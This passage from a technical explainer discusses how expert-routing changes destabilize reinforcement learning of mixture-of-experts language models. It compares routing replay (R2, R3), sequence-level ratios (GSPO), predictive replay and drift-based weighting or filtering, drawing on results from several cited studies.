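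The constraints that preserve the experts' old roles also seem to make them less able to take on new ones. Every protected version scores below MoELoRA on OCR-VQA, where forgetting is not a factor because no later task follows. The effect is clearer on TriGap, a sequence of ten tasks on which Xie and colleagues reran MoELoRA under the same conditions. SAME's average was only 2.1 points higher (46.53 against 44.45). It scored much higher on IconQA, a task from the middle of the sequence (64.03 against 43.43), but lower on the last two tasks, FloodNetVQA (81.09 against 90.41) and CLEVR (54.50 against 67.00).

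## Why can small routing changes upset reinforcement learning, and does replaying routes cure it?

Reinforcement learning compares the probability a model gave to a token when it wrote an answer with the probability it gives that token during training. Routing the token to a different expert can shift this comparison even if the model has learned nothing about the token. Replaying recorded routes removes much of this shift and has kept many runs from collapsing. But some runs do as well without replay, and it doesn't keep each expert's role stable over a whole run.

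### How the update works

Most of these studies start from an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and a grader scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers scores 1 and the rest score 0, the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely.

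Writing answers is slow, so developers often make several updates from one batch. After the first update, the model in training is no longer the one that wrote the answers. GRPO corrects for this with a ratio for each token:

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t)}$$

π(y_t) is the model's probability for the token y_t, given the prompt x and the answer so far. θ_old are the parameters that generated the answer, and θ are the current ones. The ratio multiplies the advantage. Clipping drops a token from the update once its ratio has moved far enough in the desired direction, for example above 1.27 in a good answer or below 0.8 in a bad one.

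Suppose a token had a probability of 0.5 when the model wrote it. An update then makes two nearly tied experts swap places in one layer, and the token's probability rises to 0.7, so the ratio of new to old probability is 1.4. In a good answer, clipping now drops the token, even though the jump came from the swap rather than from gradual learning. Nothing limits a high ratio in a bad answer, so a token that went from 0.01 to 0.1 would count ten times as much as normal.

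### Two engines, two sets of parameters

The model that writes the answers usually runs in different software from the model in training. An inference engine such as SGLang or vLLM generates text quickly, and a training engine such as Megatron computes the gradients. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, split the full ratio between the two into two factors:

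$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t)} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t)}}_{\text{different engines}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t)}}_{\text{different parameters}}$$

The symbol μ stands for the inference engine and π for the training engine. If a token has probability 0.50 under the inference engine, 0.45 under the training engine with the same parameters, and 0.54 under the updated model, the factors are 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 and 0.54/0.45 = 1.2, and their product is 1.08.

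The engines give different results because computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. This usually changes a dense model's probabilities slightly, but in an MoE model it can also change which of the nearly tied experts is chosen, which sends the token through different parameters.

The second factor, policy staleness, grows with each update made on the same batch. It also grows in asynchronous systems, where one set of machines keeps generating answers while another trains, so answers may come from a model several versions old.

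Engine differences affect uncertain tokens most. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, express the first factor as

$$\frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

where p and q are the training and inference engines' probabilities, and ε is the difference between their log-odds. With ε at 0.5, the ratio is 1.32 for a token with p = 0.5 but only 1.006 for one with p = 0.99. Yu and colleagues found that ε itself hardly depends on the model's confidence. Rounding explained the many small differences, while routing disagreement made the rare large ones much more common.

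### How many experts change?

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known figure for how much routing changes during reinforcement learning. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, about 10% of the experts activated for the same answer changed after each update. The model picks eight experts in each of its 48 layers, so about 38 of the 384 choices per token changed, or 0.8 per layer. Sakthivel and colleagues saw roughly as many change when they reduced the related Qwen3-30B-A3B to 4-bit precision.

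Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, also report a figure of 10%, but theirs is the share of routers, counted separately for each layer and token, that picked at least one different expert in the two engines. They ran about 20 million tokens of mathematical answers through both engines with identical parameters. On average, only about six of the 384 expert choices per token differed (1.6%), though 94% of tokens had at least one difference.

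So engine differences alone change far fewer choices than the 38 that Zheng, Liu and colleagues attribute to an update. But an update may change fewer than 38 in other runs. In *PR²*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared recorded and current routes at the end of a GRPO run that made two updates per batch. All eight experts matched in 76.9% of cases, one differed in 19.6%, and two or more differed in the remaining 3.5%. That comes to at least 13 changed choices per token, assuming the same 48 layers.

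Routing flips between engines vary by layer and token. In Ma and colleagues' measurements, the mean difference per layer rose from 0.02 in the first layer to 0.21 in layer 36, then fell in the last few. This is roughly the reverse of pretraining, where deeper layers settled sooner, and is consistent with a small rounding error that grows as it passes through the network. Mathematical tokens also changed more. The digit "0" averaged 17 changed choices, nearly three times the overall mean, which is a problem when the reward depends on getting a number right.

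### Comparing whole answers instead of tokens

Zheng, Liu and colleagues' remedy, GSPO, leaves the routing alone and changes the ratio. It uses one ratio for the whole answer y, which has |y| tokens:

$$s(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|} = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log w_t\right)$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If one flip doubles a token's probability and another halves a second token's, the two cancel. If only the doubling occurs, the ratio of a 10,000-token answer rises to 1.00007. Every token in the answer gets the same weight, so a change in one token's experts cannot make that token dominate.

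GSPO's clipping limits are correspondingly tight, at 0.9997 and 1.0004. In a 1,000-token answer, doubling the probability of one token would raise the ratio to 1.0007, and if the answer was good, clipping would exclude all of it from the update. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO did, yet it learned faster from the same amount of computation. Zheng, Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that GRPO's token-level signal is mostly noise.

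GSPO makes the update less sensitive to flips but doesn't prevent them, so their claim that it "fundamentally resolves" the problem of changing experts is too strong. In one of Ma and colleagues' set-ups, a GSPO run collapsed after 90 steps.

### Replaying a route, step by step

Routing replay tackles the flips themselves. A typical training step has three passes through the model:

1. The inference engine writes the answers.
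2. The training engine recomputes the old probabilities, using the same parameters.
3. The training engine computes the new probabilities and updates the parameters, often several times.

The original version, now called R2, records the experts chosen in the second pass and reuses them in the third. This removes flips caused by parameter changes, but the engines can still choose different experts. Ma and colleagues introduced Rollout Routing Replay, or R3, which covers both sources of mismatch by recording the experts chosen in the first pass and reusing them in both later passes.

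Only the choice of experts is fixed. For Qwen3-style routing, the training engine recomputes the gate weights from its current scores, restricted to the recorded experts:

$$g_i = \frac{I_i\, e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} I_j\, e^{s_j}}$$

Here s_i is expert i's current score, and I_i is 1 if the inference engine chose that expert and 0 otherwise. Suppose the training engine scores four experts at 2.0, 1.5, 1.48 and 0.3, and the layer uses two of them, normally experts 1 and 2. If rounding led the inference engine to choose experts 1 and 3, replay makes the training engine run those two, with weights of 0.63 and 0.37. The scores of experts 1 and 3 still receive gradients, so the router keeps learning.

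Replaying routes doesn't reproduce the original computation exactly. The hidden states, the scores and the experts' parameters may still differ from those that produced the answer (*Stale but Stable*, 2026).

Replaying routes is harder when the model is updated partway through an answer. Some systems pause a long answer, update the model, and have the new version rebuild the context and finish writing. Replay then requires the old routes for the first part's tokens, but the second part was written from a context rebuilt with new routes. Ma and colleagues list several fixes, such as training on the two parts separately, which takes extra computation, or keeping the old context, which may lower the quality of the second part.

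### Did replay stop the collapses?

R3 halved the average mismatch between the engines' probabilities, measured as KL divergence, from 0.0015 to 0.00075. The dense model Qwen3-8B had a mismatch of 0.00064. Large disagreements fell even more. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the engines' probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for about 254 tokens per million without replay and about six with it.

The size of the problem varies between models, though. Moonlight-16B-A3B, another MoE model, had a KL divergence of 0.00037 without replay, lower than the dense model's.

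Ma and colleagues then trained models on mathematics for up to 180 steps. The table gives each run's best average score over four tests and the step at which the run collapsed. Truncated importance sampling (TIS) multiplies each token's update by the ratio between the engines' probabilities, capped at 2.

| Starting model | Updates per batch | Method | Best score | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
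| Instruction-tuned | 8 | GRPO | 48.84 | Step 120 |
| Instruction-tuned | 8 | GSPO | 66.76 | None |
| Instruction-tuned | 8 | GRPO with R3 | 68.05 | None |
| Instruction-tuned | 8 | GSPO with R3 | 69.00 | None |
| Instruction-tuned | 1 | GRPO | 62.23 | Step 60 |
| Instruction-tuned | 1 | GRPO with TIS | 66.24 | Step 105 |
| Instruction-tuned | 1 | GRPO with R3 | 71.83 | None |
| Base | 1 | GRPO | 61.69 | Step 105 |
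| Base | 1 | GRPO, frozen router | 62.47 | Step 120 |
| Base | 1 | GRPO with TIS | 69.22 | None |
| Base | 1 | GRPO with R3 | 70.73 | None |

None of the runs with R3 collapsed, including those on software-engineering tasks and those with DeepSeek-V2-Lite. On the software-engineering tasks, R3 also raised the best score from 31.8 to 38.6. R3 changes little besides the routing mismatch, so these results are good causal evidence that the mismatch contributed to the collapses. Rising mismatch alone would have been weaker evidence, because a model's failure may itself make the two engines' results differ more.

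The frozen-router run also collapsed, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the trouble involves the whole model and not only the router's parameters. But a frozen router's assignments can still change when its inputs change, as described earlier, and the rounding differences between engines remain, so this run doesn't show what would happen if the routes themselves were fixed.

R3 has spread beyond research experiments. The MoE model ZAYA1-8B (2026) was trained with routing replay during reinforcement learning. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a production training system with an optional R3 setting that also supports multi-turn conversations.

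### When replay helps and when it doesn't

Zheng, Lin and colleagues judged R3 less favourably after experiments that used hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. They trained a 30-billion-parameter MoE model with 8-bit inference and 16-bit training, which makes the two engines' outputs differ more than usual. Each update used 1,024 answers, and they varied the number of updates per batch.

With one update per batch, R3 reduced the mismatch but didn't improve the scores. R2 has no effect in this case because the parameters haven't changed since the routes were recorded. The best method was plain policy-gradient training with a correction for the difference between the engines' probabilities. Without that correction, training collapsed quickly even with R3. R2 beat R3 with two updates per batch, but with four or eight, R3 did better and R2 eventually became unstable. With several updates per batch,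 leaving out either replay or clipping made training collapse early.

Zheng, Lin and colleagues hypothesize that replay trains a slightly different model from the one people will use, because training uses recorded experts and the finished model chooses its own. R2 avoids this bias in the first update from each batch, when the recorded experts are still the model's own choices. R3 has it from the start, since the inference engine may have chosen different experts. With few updates per batch, the bias outweighs the gain in stability, but with many updates the gain is larger. This hypothesis fits the order of the results.

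The single-update result contradicts Ma and colleagues, who saw large gains from R3 in that setting. Zheng, Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study's shorter runs and higher inference precision. The choice of baseline also matters, because most of R3's advantage in the earlier study was over GRPO with no correction for differences between the training and inference engines. Compared with GRPO plus TIS, R3 gained only 1.5 points on the base model, and adding TIS to R3 lowered the score. On the instruction-tuned model, however, R3 beat TIS by 5.6 points and TIS collapsed, so the two studies do disagree.

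### What replay costs

The storage needed for recorded routes is manageable. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a route takes 768 bytes per token (48 layers, eight experts, two bytes each), which is 1/128 of the memory the inference engine already uses to store the context. A full training batch could need up to 48 GB, or about 1.5 GB on each of 32 machines. Throughput fell by about 3% in Ma and colleagues' test. Still, *Miles v0.1* describes recorded routes as "cheap to replay but expensive to carry", because every token's routes have to be transferred from the inference engine to the training engine.

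The effect on learning is harder to judge. If the current router would pick expert 2 but the recorded route has expert 3, neither expert 2 nor its score gets any gradient from that token. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can bias the gradient compared with letting the current router choose. The proof does not show that the bias is large, and expert 2 can still learn from other tokens.

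Ma and colleagues regard the same effect as a benefit. In their view, an answer's reward should train the experts that helped produce it, and training others adds noise. Jin and colleagues, like Dong and colleagues, want the reward to train the experts that the model would use now. Both positions are reasonable, since the first credits the computation that earned the reward and the second improves the model that will produce the next answer. The two approaches differ more as the router moves away from the recorded routes.

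### Predicting the next route

Dong and colleagues try to get both benefits by recording the experts that the router is about to prefer. Their method, Predictive Routing Replay, adds a small matrix W_p to each router, initially all zeros. When the system records a route for a hidden state h, it selects

$$\hat{\mathcal{I}} = \text{TopK}\big(h\,W_{\text{old}} + h\,W_p\big)$$

where W_old holds the router's weights before the update. Training replays these experts. Meanwhile, W_p learns to turn the old scores into those of the updated router, and the improved prediction takes effect when the next batch is recorded.

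On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the average score over four mathematics tests rose sharply:

| Updates per batch | GRPO | GSPO | GRPO with ordinary replay (R2) | GRPO with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.74 | 35.76 | 37.55 | 46.80 |
| 4 | 30.60 | 36.51 | 33.24 | 46.24 |
| 8 | 30.31 | 33.16 | 33.74 | 41.90 |

Recorded and current routes also agreed more often with prediction. At the end of training, all eight experts matched in 91% to 92% of cases, compared with 88.8% with ordinary replay.

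The improvement in agreement is small, yet accuracy rose by 8 to 13 points. On Moonlight-16B-A3B the gain over ordinary replay was only 1.2 to 3.4 points, and on OLMoE-1B-7B it was less than one point. The prediction may help Qwen in some way other than keeping routes current, for instance by increasing exploration of experts that the old router would not have chosen. A run that replaced the learned scores with random ones of the same size would help separate these explanations.

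### Dropping answers or giving tokens less weight

Router Drift Control, from Jin and colleagues, filters out answers whose routing has drifted instead of replaying routes. For each answer, it compares how often each expert ran in the inference engine with how often it would run in the current model. The drift is half the sum of the absolute differences in each layer, averaged over layers. Among answers of similar length, the method discards the 8% with the highest drift and trains on the rest, using the current router's own choices.

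Jin and colleagues combined this filter with TIS. With 16 updates per batch, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 77.0 on the 2024 AIME with the combination, 70.6 with TIS alone, 61.0 with R3 and 53.4 with plain GRPO. In asynchronous training the scores were 71.2, 65.0, 68.7 and 63.4, in the same order. The comparison with R3 isn't quite fair because R3 ran without TIS. With 16 updates per batch, TIS alone already beat R3 by 9.6 points, so the filter doesn't explain most of the 16-point gap.

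Like other load measures, the drift score does not detect when tokens swap experts, but it may still identify badly outdated answers. Discarding 8% of answers at random would be a useful control.

A gentler option is to keep every answer but give less weight to tokens whose routing has shifted. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, tried freezing the router and replaying routes, and were satisfied with neither. Their method, RSPO, multiplies each token's clipped ratio by

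$$\gamma_t = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{LK}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|\log r^{(\ell,k)}_{\text{new}} - \log r^{(\ell,k)}_{\text{old}}\big|\right)$$

L is the number of layers, K is the number of experts chosen in each layer, and r is the router's probability for an expert that the old model used. If those probabilities change by about 10% on average, γ is about 0.9. A minimum value for γ keeps tokens from losing all their influence. A minimum of 0.2 slowed learning, while 0.5 and 0.8 worked about equally well.

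On five mathematics tests, RSPO averaged 77.1, GSPO 76.4 and GRPO 71.5. The model averaged 74.2 before reinforcement learning, so plain GRPO made it worse. RSPO's lead over GSPO is too small to mean much.

*PADD* (Peng, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a related weight as one part of a method in which an MoE model learns from a dense teacher. The weight is exp(−λΓ), where Γ is the distance between the router's old and new probabilities and λ sets how strongly that distance reduces the weight. It applies only to below-average answers, where a low enough ratio triggers clipping, so the tokens whose routing shifted most can drop out of the update.

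Peng and colleagues also measured how much each method stabilized routing, using three runs per method. The table gives the average Γ late in training.

| Method | Step 480 | Step 540 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| RSPO | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| PADD's weighting | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

PADD's weighting reduced the shift by almost half at step 600. The shift is a distance between lists of probabilities, so a shift of 0.18 doesn't mean that 18% of experts changed.

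### Steady within an update, free to move over the run

All of these methods deal with the short gap between writing an answer and learning from it. Replay keeps an answer's route fixed while the model trains on that answer. For the next batch, the updated model writes new answers and the system records their routes. The router chooses experts afresh for these answers, without being constrained by the old routes.

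The router also keeps training through the masked softmax between recordings, so small shifts can add up. Ma and colleagues' runs with eight updates per batch had up to 1,440 updates in 180 steps. If each update permanently changed one choice in a thousand, only about 24% of the original choices would remain. The true figure could be much higher, because changes can reverse. In the released models described earlier, expert importance changed little over the later post-training stages. But developers can consider a run stable because its scores rise and it doesn't collapse, even while experts gradually exchange tokens.

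PADD's figures have the same limit. Γ compares the router with its state before the previous update, so a low value means that individual updates were small, but the total change could still be large. Peng and colleagues propose a consistency measure that compares each expert's average routing probabilities at two different training steps, but it too averages over tokens.

Teams that use R3 already record routes, so they could also measure how much routing drifts during training. They could save some answers from the first step with their recorded routes, run the same text through the final model without replay, and count how many of the 384 choices per token still match. The experts' own parameters also change throughout training, so checking whether a supposed algebra expert still does algebra would also require removing it before and after training and comparing the effects.
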